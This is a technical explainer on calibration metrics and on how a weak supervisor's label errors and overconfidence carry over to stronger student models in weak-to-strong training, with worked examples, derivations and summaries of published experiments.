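# How overconfidence and miscalibration pass from weak supervisors to stronger models

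## What is miscalibration, and how can a weaker model train a stronger one?

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Many machine-learning models attach a probability to each answer, and people or other software use that probability to decide whether to act on the answer, check it or discard it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the usual example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, a calibrated model gets 80 right. A miscalibrated model is overconfident if it gets fewer right, such as 60, and underconfident if it gets more right, such as 95.

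The problem gets harder when one model learns from another. Developers often train a language model on answers, probabilities or preferences from a smaller model, a human rater, or a reward model, which scores answers roughly as a human rater would. The source of this training signal is called the supervisor, and the model that learns from it is called the student. If the supervisor is overconfident, the student may become just as overconfident, become more so, or avoid the fault. This matters most when the student is more capable than its supervisor, because people may have to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check.

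### Measuring the mismatch

In symbols, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Calibration is a property of groups of answers and is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model that states 0.7 confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell from its confidence which answers are wrong.

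The simplest measure of miscalibration is the overconfidence gap: mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The trouble is that opposite errors cancel, so a model that is underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones can have a gap of zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this. It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the distance between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances, with fuller bins counting for more:

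ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Ten invented answers show how the calculation goes. The bins are 0.1 wide, and empty bins drop out.

| Bin | Confidence and outcome of each answer | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Distance | Distance × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.99 right, 0.97 right, 0.95 right, 0.93 right | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
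| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.88 wrong, 0.85 right, 0.82 wrong | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.517 | 0.155 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.68 wrong, 0.65 wrong, 0.62 wrong | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.650 | 0.195 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.366. Over all ten answers, the mean confidence is 0.834 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the overconfidence gap is +0.334. The gap is smaller than the ECE because the model is slightly underconfident in the top bin, and the gap subtracts that error while ECE adds it.

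ECE has no sign, so a nonzero value can mix overconfidence with underconfidence, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) caution in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. It should therefore be reported with the gap. ECE also depends on the bins. With all ten answers in a single bin, the same model's ECE falls to 0.334. The choice of bins seems to matter less on larger samples. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared two kinds of confidence on sets of roughly 700 to 1,200 questions, and changing how they estimated ECE moved the difference between the two by at most 0.027.

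The model in the table is badly overconfident, but it has good discrimination, meaning that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, AUROC is the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here, five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs, and only one is out of order (the wrong answer at 0.88 ranks above the right one at 0.85), so the AUROC is 0.96. Subtracting 0.334 from every confidence removes the overconfidence gap and leaves the AUROC unchanged. The confidences are still miscalibrated, though, because the top four answers now average 0.626 and are all right, while the bottom three average 0.316 and are all wrong.

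A model can also be calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that assigns 0.6 to everything and is right 60% of the time. Real language models can partly tell the two apart. In the published results that Yona et al. collected, AUROC on factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant withholding 52% of the correct answers too.

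*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed an older measure, for weather forecasts, that responds to both properties. For a right-or-wrong outcome, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. ECE is not, because a model can bring it to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. The ten answers in the table have a Brier score of 0.275, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would get by giving 0.5 every time. Just over half of its score comes from the two wrong answers at 0.88 and 0.82.

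### Three things called confidence

All these formulas require a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was right. For language models, the confidence can come from three sources.

One measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Researchers often take the geometric mean instead, so that long answers don't score low just for being long. The other two measures are forms of stated confidence, which the model writes in its reply either as a number ("I am 80% sure") or in words ("it is likely that"). Chatbot users normally see only the written reply, not the token probabilities.

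The three kinds of confidence can disagree, and the probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang asked five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then held the guess and the stated number fixed and measured the token probability of the same guess after different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the guess. With the bare question, the models were underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but with the original prompt they were overconfident in all 20. In 8 of the 20, the change of prompt also changed whether the stated number or the token probability had the lower ECE. A claim that a model is overconfident therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of confidence and the prompt.

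A model's wording is an even looser guide to its confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether each model used its own hedging phrases consistently, even if not the way people do. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they estimated internal confidence by sampling further answers and counting how many contradicted the original, then averaged the results for each phrase. The averages for different phrases were close together and shifted from one dataset to the next. Most models seemed to keep their phrases in a stable order, but much of that stability came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation across datasets dropped from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it barely changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. A likely reason,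 according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), is that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows.

Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old by now, but the experiment shows that a model's probabilities can contain useful information that its text doesn't give readers.

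A student trained on its supervisor's probabilities adjusts its own probabilities, while a student trained on written answers can pick up the numbers and phrases the supervisor uses to express confidence. Overconfidence might pass through only one of these channels, so findings about token probabilities may not hold for stated confidence.

### Hard labels, soft labels and the weak-to-strong setup

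A supervisor can label an example in two ways. A hard label is a single answer, such as "true", and is the same whether the supervisor's probability for that answer was 0.51 or 0.99. A soft label gives a probability for each possible answer, such as 0.7 for "true" and 0.3 for "false", so the student also learns from the supervisor's confidence. An overconfident supervisor that uses soft labels therefore trains its student to match inflated probabilities. If a student trained on hard labels becomes overconfident, the overconfidence must have another cause.

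The standard experiment with a weak supervisor comes from a team at OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It starts from two pretrained models, a small one and a large one, which have learned from general text but not yet from the task at hand. Fine-tuning is the further training that fits them to that task. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the small model on true labels, meaning the correct answers. This model is the supervisor. Let it label a fresh set of examples.
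2. Fine-tune the large model on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. This model is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. This is the ceiling: what the large model can do with good supervision.

Burns and colleagues used soft labels for 22 language-classification tasks. For chess puzzles, the student trained on the supervisor's chosen move, which is a hard label. They summarised each result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

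PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise Qwen-14B on science questions. The supervisor was right 64.7% of the time, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%. The student gained 13.2 of a possible 28.7 percentage points, a PGR of 0.46. PGR can also be negative. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, a student trained with a method meant to help it disagree with bad labels scored 62.2%, below its supervisor's 64.9%, for a PGR of −0.11.

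Most students in the 2023 experiments beat their supervisors, and the setup is still in use. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small Qwen models, and a group of Claude agents then raised it to 0.97. The gains vanished in production, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, which is a reason to be cautious about a high score on one test bed.

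A more basic problem with using PGR to study miscalibration is that, in these examples, it measures only accuracy. A student could recover the whole gap and still be 99% confident in every wrong answer. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the papers that also measured the student's ECE, using small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families.

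The small model stands in for a human supervisor. Developers now train assistants largely by having people rate the models' answers, which works when the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. Human ratings of that code would be weak labels, full of errors the raters could not see. Researchers can't directly measure how well a model learns from such ratings, because nobody has the true labels to score it against. When a small model is the supervisor, they can withhold the true labels during training and then use them to score the stronger model.

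The substitution is imperfect, and Burns and colleagues name two ways today's students differ from future models. Future models will probably model human judgment in detail, so they may copy human errors more easily than today's students copy a small model's errors. Today's large models were also pretrained on a great deal of human-level work, which may make their abilities artificially easy to draw out. Both differences could make results look better in the experiments than they would in the real case. For calibration, the first seems more worrying, because a student that can predict where its human raters go wrong can learn to be confident in the same places.

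### What counts as inheriting, amplifying or correcting

To compare a student's miscalibration with its supervisor's, researchers can give both the same test questions, score their answers against true labels, and calculate each one's overconfidence gap. The student inherits the supervisor's miscalibration if its gap is about the same, amplifies it if its gap has the same sign but is further from zero, and corrects it if its gap is closer to zero. A student with a gap of −0.15 whose supervisor has a gap of +0.15 fits none of these descriptions, because it is as underconfident as the supervisor is overconfident.

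The comparison requires true labels. Suppose a student is 90% confident on average and agrees with its supervisor on 90% of the questions. If we score it against the supervisor's answers, the gap between its confidence and its measured accuracy is zero. But if the supervisor is right only 65% of the time, the student's real accuracy may be far below 90%, and this score would not show that it is overconfident.

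The gap can also shrink because accuracy rises while confidence stays the same. In the science-question results from Lang and colleagues, the supervisor is right 64.7% of the time and the student 77.9%. If both had a mean confidence of 80% (an invented figure), the supervisor's gap would be +15.3 percentage points and the student's only +2.1. By the definition, the student would have corrected the supervisor's overconfidence, even though it was just as confident. To inherit the full gap, it would need a mean confidence of 93.2%. Readers therefore need the mean confidence and accuracy as well as the gap, so they can tell which of the two changed.

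A matching gap also doesn't show that the supervisor caused it, because students can already be miscalibrated before the supervisor trains them. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models. Each pair was a base model, which had only been pretrained, and the version that its developer had trained further to follow instructions. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the ECE was 0.018 in the base model and 0.262 in the instruction-tuned one. ECE was also higher in the instruction-tuned version in the other four pairs. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) describe the same pattern in earlier research in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

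Part of that contrast comes from the prompt, as one would expect from Kim and Kang's results. In a separate test with LLaMA-3-8B, Huang and colleagues counted the wrong answers that each model gave with a probability of at least 0.95. The base model gave 18. The tuned model gave 637 in its normal chat format, but 108 when it received the same bare prompts as the base model. The remaining sixfold increase over the base model comes from the tuned model's weights.

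The same final calibration gap can result from training that made a student better or worse. If a base model with almost no calibration error learns from an overconfident supervisor and ends up with a gap of +0.15, the training has probably made it worse. If an instruction-tuned model starts at +0.26 and ends at +0.15, the training has made it better, whatever the supervisor's gap was. Burns and colleagues used base models as students, which makes the effect of training fairly easy to isolate. Other experiments need to measure the student's calibration before training.

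Fine-tuning can produce overconfidence even when every label is correct. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was much more overconfident than a 5-layer one, and that calibration error grew with a network's depth and width. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. Size alone does not determine calibration, since *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families of image models are both highly accurate and well calibrated. Weak-to-strong experiments still need a control for this effect, and the ceiling model provides one. It has the same size and starting point as the student but learns from true labels. If it is as overconfident as the student, the supervisor's labels are probably not the cause.

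## What confidence does a student learn from wrong labels?

Wrong labels can push a student's confidence above or below its accuracy, depending largely on whether the supervisor's errors can be predicted from the input. Predictable errors tend to make the student overconfident. For example, if a supervisor always reads sarcastic reviews as positive, the student can learn that rule and copy it. Random errors, which nothing in the input predicts, tend to make the student underconfident. A supervisor makes this kind of error when it sometimes clicks the wrong button.

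### Why students match the labels

Developers usually train classifiers and language models to minimise cross-entropy. The loss on one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the student assigned to the label. It is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1.

Take a large number of examples that the student can't tell apart, and suppose the supervisor labels a share q of them "true". If the student gives "true" a probability of s, its average loss is

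−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s)

The slope of this expression is −q/s + (1 − q)/(1 − s), which is zero only at s = q. So with unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the student's probability equals the share of "true" labels, whether or not those labels are correct. The same holds for soft labels, where q is the average probability that the supervisor gives to "true".

*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for any number of possible answers and for error rates that vary from input to input. A student trained on noisy labels without correction learns the probabilities of those labels, so its confidence generally differs from its chance of being right. The proof compares confidence with accuracy one input at a time. ECE can understate these gaps because it groups inputs that have the same confidence, so an overconfident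 answer can offset an underconfident one in the same group.

For two possible answers and purely random errors, the learned probability has a simple formula. Let p be the probability that "true" is the correct answer, given the input, and let the supervisor flip the correct answer at a rate of r. A "true" label can arise because the answer is "true" and the supervisor leaves it alone, or because the answer is "false" and the supervisor flips it. Adding the two gives

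q = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = (1 − 2r)p + r

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives this formula and shows that the student's preferred answer stays the same as long as r is below 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides shows why:

q − 0.5 = (1 − 2r)(p − 0.5)

When a supervisor flips "true" and "false" labels at random and at equal rates, the distance of every probability from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, and no probability crosses 0.5. If the supervisor flips 20% of its labels, the factor is 0.6, so a probability of 1.0 becomes 0.8, 0.9 becomes 0.74, and 0.5 doesn't change. The student's answers are as accurate as if every label had been correct, but the student is less confident in them. Let p be the probability that "true" is correct, q the probability the student learns, and r the flip rate. When "true" is the likelier answer, the student's confidence minus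 its accuracy is q − p = −r(2p − 1), which is never positive. These flips can therefore only cause underconfidence, and the effect is largest on questions with a clear answer.

Unequal rates are more dangerous. If the supervisor flips "true" to "false" at rate a and "false" to "true" at rate b, the student learns a probability of (1 − a − b)p + b for an input that is "true" with probability p, as *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) also derives. Suppose the supervisor flips 40% of the "true" answers and none of the "false" ones. For an input with an 80% chance of being "true", the student learns a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. It answers "false" with a confidence of 0.52 but is right only 20% of the time, so it is overconfident even though the individual flips were unpredictable.

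When questions have more than two possible answers, evenly spread mistakes do less damage because no single wrong answer gets all of them. If there are ten options and the supervisor gets 40% of clear-cut questions wrong at random, the student learns to give the right answer a probability of 0.6 and each wrong one only about 0.04.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports an experiment close to this calculation. The student was a text model with about 395 million parameters that chooses among fixed answers, such as which department should handle a support ticket. A much larger language model wrote its 2,818 training examples, so this was not weak-to-strong training. Khan and Misri replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and tested the student on 1,065 examples whose labels they left unchanged.

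| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 |
| 10%, any wrong answer | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 |
| 20%, any wrong answer | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 |
| 40%, any wrong answer | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 |
| 20%, the most confusable wrong answer | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 |

When Khan and Misri replaced labels with wrong ones, the student's mean confidence fell by about as many points as the percentage of labels replaced, roughly as the theory predicts, while accuracy fell much less. When they always used the most confusable wrong answer, accuracy fell further but confidence was almost the same. The student was still underconfident, probably because Khan and Misri picked the examples to mislabel at random, so it could not predict which labels would be wrong.

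They trained only one model at each noise level. After training, their software rescales the student's confidence to fit a held-back set of examples, and that set contained the same share of wrong labels, so some of the fall in confidence may come from the rescaling. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that label noise harms recalibration more than it harms training, which supports using recalibration methods that allow for wrong labels.

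### A supervisor that is right 80% of the time

An invented example shows how much the student's confidence depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. Every question has two options and one clear answer. The supervisor gives hard labels and is right 80% of the time. The student has unlimited data and learns to predict the labels as well as the input allows.

If 80% of a supervisor's labels are right and its errors are random, then 80% of the labels are right on every kind of question. The student learns to give the right answer a probability of 0.8 each time. Its most probable answer is therefore always right, and it is underconfident by 0.2.

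Now suppose the supervisor's errors are predictable. It mislabels every question containing a double negative, and these make up 20% of the questions. Because the errors are consistent, the student learns to give the supervisor's answer a probability of 1.0 on every question. It is right 80% of the time, so it is overconfident by 0.2.

A real supervisor probably makes both kinds of error. Suppose it is wrong on every question in a recognisable 10% of the total, and makes random errors on one in nine of the remaining questions, which is another 10% of the total. The student is always wrong on the recognisable 10%, with a confidence of 1.0, and always right on the other 90%, with a confidence of 0.889. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 0.9, so the overconfidence gap is zero, but the ECE is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2.

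This student looks calibrated on average, but it is more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one, so its AUROC is 0, the worst possible discrimination. A user who kept only its most confident answers would keep the mistakes.

Soft labels change the confidence the student learns. Suppose the supervisor is right 80% of the time but gives 0.95 to whichever answer it picks, so it is overconfident by 0.15. If its errors are random, the right answer gets 0.95 on 80% of the labels and 0.05 on the rest, and the student learns the average, 0.77. If its errors are predictable, the student copies the supervisor's 0.95.

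| Labels | Supervisor's errors | Student's mean confidence | Student's accuracy | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Random | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Hard | Predictable | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hard | Half random, half predictable | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Soft, 0.95 | Random | 0.77 | 1.00 | −0.23 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
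| Soft, 0.95 | Predictable | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

All three students trained on hard labels have the same ECE, although one never makes a mistake and another makes every mistake with full confidence, but their Brier scores differ. A student trained on the supervisor's soft labels is less confident than one trained on hard labels, even though the supervisor is overconfident, because cross-entropy treats a hard label as a probability of 1.

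A calibrated supervisor doesn't guarantee a calibrated student. Suppose a supervisor answers two-choice questions with 80% accuracy and gives 0.8 to each answer it picks. A student that could predict the supervisor's errors would copy its answers and its confidence, so it would also be right 80% of the time and calibrated. If the errors were random, the student would learn the average probability the supervisor gives the correct answer, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. It would be right every time, and so underconfident by 0.32.

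Whether an error counts as random also depends on the student. A small model that always picks its most probable answer gives the same label every time for the same input, so a capable enough student with unlimited data could in principle predict all of the small model's mistakes. The random case covers the errors that the student can't predict, because the pattern behind them is too complex or the examples are too few.

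### When the student memorises its labels

Real training sets are limited, and most give each input only one label. A large network can fit each label separately, including the wrong ones. The confidence it learns then depends on how long it trains.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that image classifiers usually learn simple patterns, which many examples share, before they memorise individual examples. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network gave the true class even for many of the mislabelled pictures, but later it gave the wrong labels it had been trained on.

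This happens because, in cross-entropy training, each picture pulls on the network in proportion to the difference between its label and the network's current probability. Let s be the probability that the network gives to the true class. With 40% of the labels wrong, the correctly labelled pictures pull s up with total strength 0.6(1 − s), and the mislabelled ones pull it down with 0.4s. At the start of training, when s is about 0.1, these strengths are 0.54 and 0.04, so s rises. The pulls balance at s = 0.6, which is also the value that training on unlimited data would give.

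A network that had to treat all the pictures alike would stop there. A network with enough parameters can also adjust to the quirks of each picture, so it raises s where the label is right and lowers it where the label is wrong, until it fits both kinds of label. Liu and colleagues proved that both phases occur even in a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points, if the points have enough dimensions.

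Near the balance point, the network would give mostly right answers with a confidence of only about 0.6. Image classifiers go through a similar underconfident phase before they fit the wrong labels, and their underconfidence is greater when more labels are wrong. Khan and Misri trained their students for only four passes through the data, so training may have stopped during this phase.

Feng and colleagues worked out where the process ends if nothing stops it. They assume that the training set contains every possible input, that each input appears once with a single randomly drawn label, and that the network reduces its training loss as far as it can go. The loss for each input is then lowest when the network gives its one label a probability of 1. Confidence is 1 everywhere, and so

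ECE = 1 − accuracy

This result reverses the earlier one for the supervisor with random errors and hard labels. The student that memorises its labels has a confidence of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.8, the same as the student that copies predictable errors. In a long training run, its overconfidence gap could start near −0.2, pass through zero and end near +0.2, so a student may have no gap only because training happened to stop when the gap was near zero.

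Knowing the supervisor's error rate doesn't prevent the collapse. Forward correction uses that rate to convert the student's probabilities into predicted label probabilities before calculating the loss. With unlimited data, it recovers the true probabilities and gives perfect calibration. But for a single "true" label from a supervisor that flips 20% of its labels, the corrected loss is −log(0.8s + 0.2(1 − s)), where s is the student's probability of "true", and this is again lowest at s = 1. When Feng and colleagues gave the method the exact error rates for two image datasets, its accuracy rose early in training and then fell to the level of a network trained without correction.

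The equation describes an extreme case. In use, a student receives inputs that were not in its training set. It has no memorised labels for these inputs, so its confidence depends on how it generalises. Language-model students that go through their data only once or twice may also stop training long before they memorise it.

The assumption of one label per input also matters. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) defines memorisation of a repeated input as reproducing the proportions of the labels seen for it, so an input with two "true" labels and one "false" label gets a probability of two-thirds for "true". Suppose the supervisor with 80% accuracy labels every question three times, with independent random errors. All three labels agree on 52% of the questions, and a student that memorises them has a confidence of 1 on those questions and two-thirds on the rest. Its mean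 confidence is 0.84 and its accuracy is 0.896, so the two extra labels per question change the gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) from +0.20 to −0.06. This result requires the student to treat the repeated inputs as identical. Liu points out that a network can memorise each label separately when the inputs are merely similar.

### Are real labelling errors random?

Much of the theory and many of the experiments use synthetic errors, which researchers create by changing labels at random. People and models make mistakes that are easier for a student to learn than random ones, so these results probably understate the harm from wrong labels.

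The best-known comparison of human and synthetic label errors on images is *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021). Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid online workers to label the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, with three workers for each picture. They then made synthetic labels that confused each pair of classes as often as the workers did, but regardless of what was in the individual picture. The workers' errors did depend on the picture. Within a single class, such as deer, different groups of similar-looking pictures received different wrong labels.

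In the noisiest version, which kept a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, 40% of the labels were wrong. With standard training, a network reached 77.7% accuracy from these labels and 86.7% from the synthetic ones. The gap was 4.4 points when the workers' majority vote decided the label, and only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Wei and colleagues counted a picture as memorised once the network gave some class a probability above 0.95. The network memorised wrong human labels more readily than synthetic ones, so it became highly confident in more of the human mistakes.

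Text models behave similarly. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned a language model to label the parts of speech in tweets, with up to 20% of the training labels wrong. Its true accuracy stayed high when the errors were synthetic but fell steadily when they came from people. In the second case, its accuracy on a test set with the same kind of human errors seemed to rise, so anyone who scored this student against its supervisors' labels would have thought it was improving.

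*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compares real label errors from six sources, including the language model GPT-3.5, with synthetic errors that have the same rates of confusion between classes. Students marked the names of people, places and organisations in news articles and were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed names and false ones. They scored 2.5 points lower on average with the real errors than with the synthetic ones, and 6.0 points lower when the labels came from GPT-3.5. With labels from hand-written rules, however, they scored 2.8 points higher than with the matching synthetic errors.

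The students also memorised real errors immediately, but synthetic ones only after a delay. A student of a real supervisor may therefore have little or no underconfident phase, and stopping its training early may not help much.

Newer labelling models make fewer mistakes, but students still pick up many of them. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) fine-tuned small models on text in which large models had marked the names. On each of four datasets, the student's F1 was within about 3 points of the large model's own F1. On OntoNotes, for example, the large model scored 66.2 and the student 65.5.

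The scores could be close partly because some passages are hard for any model. But difficulty can't fully explain this, because students trained on correct labels scored 9 to 17 points higher on the same datasets.

These studies of text measured accuracy, not calibration, so they show that students learn the errors but don't show how confident the students are in them. In both studies of language-model labels, the supervisor was also much larger than the student. A student stronger than its supervisor might copy fewer mistakes because it can already answer more questions correctly, or more mistakes because it can detect subtler patterns in them.

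## How far can a student's calibration move from its supervisor's?

A student that reproduces its supervisor's probabilities almost exactly must have almost the same confidence. Yao and colleagues also derived a limit on the difference between the two models' calibration errors, and this limit depends only on how closely the student imitates the supervisor. But their proof has a gap. Even a tiny change in probabilities can change many of the student's answers, so its accuracy and calibration can differ greatly from the supervisor's.

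### The bound and its proof

The bound uses marginal calibration error (MCE), which covers the probability of every possible answer and not only the one the model picks. Let f_i(x) be the probability that a model gives to answer i on input x. Then

MCE(f) = sum over answers i of E|f_i(x) − P(i is correct | f_i(x))|

where E is the average over inputs. MCE runs from 0 to 2. With two possible answers it is twice the ECE, because a model that gives "true" ten points too much also gives "false" ten points too little.

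Yao and colleagues measure imitation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the supervisor gives answer i a probability of w_i and the student gives it s_i, the divergence on that input is

KL = sum over answers i of w_i log(w_i ÷ s_i)

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Let d be its average over all inputs. For a student that learns from soft labels, the cross-entropy loss equals d plus a constant, so training pushes d down directly. The bound is

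|MCE(student) − MCE(supervisor)| ≤ 2√(1 − e^(−d))

With two possible answers, both sides halve, and the ECE can move by at most √(1 − e^(−d)). This limit is about 0.10 when d = 0.01 and 0.31 when d = 0.1.

These limits are loose. Suppose the supervisor gives 0.80 to its answer on every question and the student gives 0.85 to the same answer. The KL divergence is 0.009 and the limit is 0.095, nearly twice the actual confidence difference of 0.05. The limits also don't determine whether the student is better or worse calibrated than its supervisor. If the supervisor's ECE is 0.05 and d is 0.01, the student's ECE could be anywhere from 0 to 0.15, and the student could be underconfident even if the supervisor is overconfident.

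The proof has four steps:

1. Let b_i(x) be the true probability that answer i is correct for input x. Replace each model's MCE with the average of the summed distances |f_i(x) − b_i(x)|.
2. Apply the triangle inequality. The student can be further from b than the supervisor is, or closer to it, by at most the distance between student and supervisor.
3. Bound that distance on each input. It is twice the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(1 − e^(−KL)).
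4. Average over inputs. The curve √(1 − e^(−KL)) flattens as KL grows, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at most its value at the average divergence, d.

Steps 2 to 4 are sound, though the bound in step 3 could be tighter. Pinsker's inequality bounds the same distance by √(KL/2), which would lower the two limits above from 0.10 to 0.07 and from 0.31 to 0.22. It is tighter whenever d is below about 1.6.

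The gap is in step 1. MCE, like ECE, groups inputs that receive the same probability, while its replacement treats each input separately, so the two are generally different.

An invented example shows that a student's ECE can differ from its supervisor's by far more than the bound allows. The answer is "true" for half of the questions, and the supervisor always gives 0.5 to both answers, so its ECE is 0. The student always gives 0.51 to the correct answer, so it is right every time but its ECE is 0.49. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.0002, which by the bound should limit the change in ECE to 0.014.

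The limit does hold for the input-by-input distance from the true probabilities. It also holds for mean confidence, because a model's highest probability can't change by more than the total variation distance. In the invented case, confidence moved by 0.01 while accuracy went from 50% to 100%. If student and supervisor give the same answer to every question, their accuracy is equal, and the limit holds for the overconfidence gap too. A close imitator therefore inherits its supervisor's mean confidence, but it inherits the overconfidence gap only to the extent that it gives the same answers. Developers who use weak-to-strong training want the student to give different, better answers.

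### Calibration in GPT-2 and Pythia students

Yao and colleagues also trained real students, using four sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The task came from CAI-Harmless, a dataset in which each prompt has a preferred reply and a rejected one. A model scores both replies, and the difference between the scores gives its probability that the preferred reply is better. They used separate sets of 4,000 examples to train the supervisor, to train the student on the supervisor's soft labels, and for testing.

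The smallest model in each family was already well calibrated after training on true labels. Pythia-70M had an accuracy of 92.45% and an ECE of 0.049, and GPT-2-Base had 90.95% and 0.042. This left little overconfidence for a student to inherit. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so Pythia-70M's average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 7.55 percentage points.

Larger students tended to have a higher ECE. For a given student, accuracy rose with the size of the supervisor, while the student's ECE first fell and then rose. Yao and colleagues suggest that two effects compete, because a larger supervisor makes predictions closer to the student's own but is less well calibrated. This explanation is plausible, but it treats an upper limit on ECE as a prediction, and the actual ECE can be anywhere below that limit.

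In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues show that differences in accuracy confound comparisons of ECE between models. Accuracy and model size changed together in the experiments that produced the U-shape, so the U-shape may partly reflect accuracy.

The most direct test of imitation kept the supervisor fixed and trained the students for more passes through the data. Pythia-70M supervised the three larger Pythia models, and GPT-2-Base supervised the three larger GPT-2 models. With more training, the students' accuracy and ECE both fell towards the supervisor's. GPT-2-XL, the largest of the GPT-2 students, ended up less accurate than GPT-2-Base.

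In this experiment, students that imitated their supervisors more closely inherited the supervisors' good calibration but were less accurate. Students might inherit overconfidence in the same way, but the experiment could not test this because both supervisors were well calibrated.

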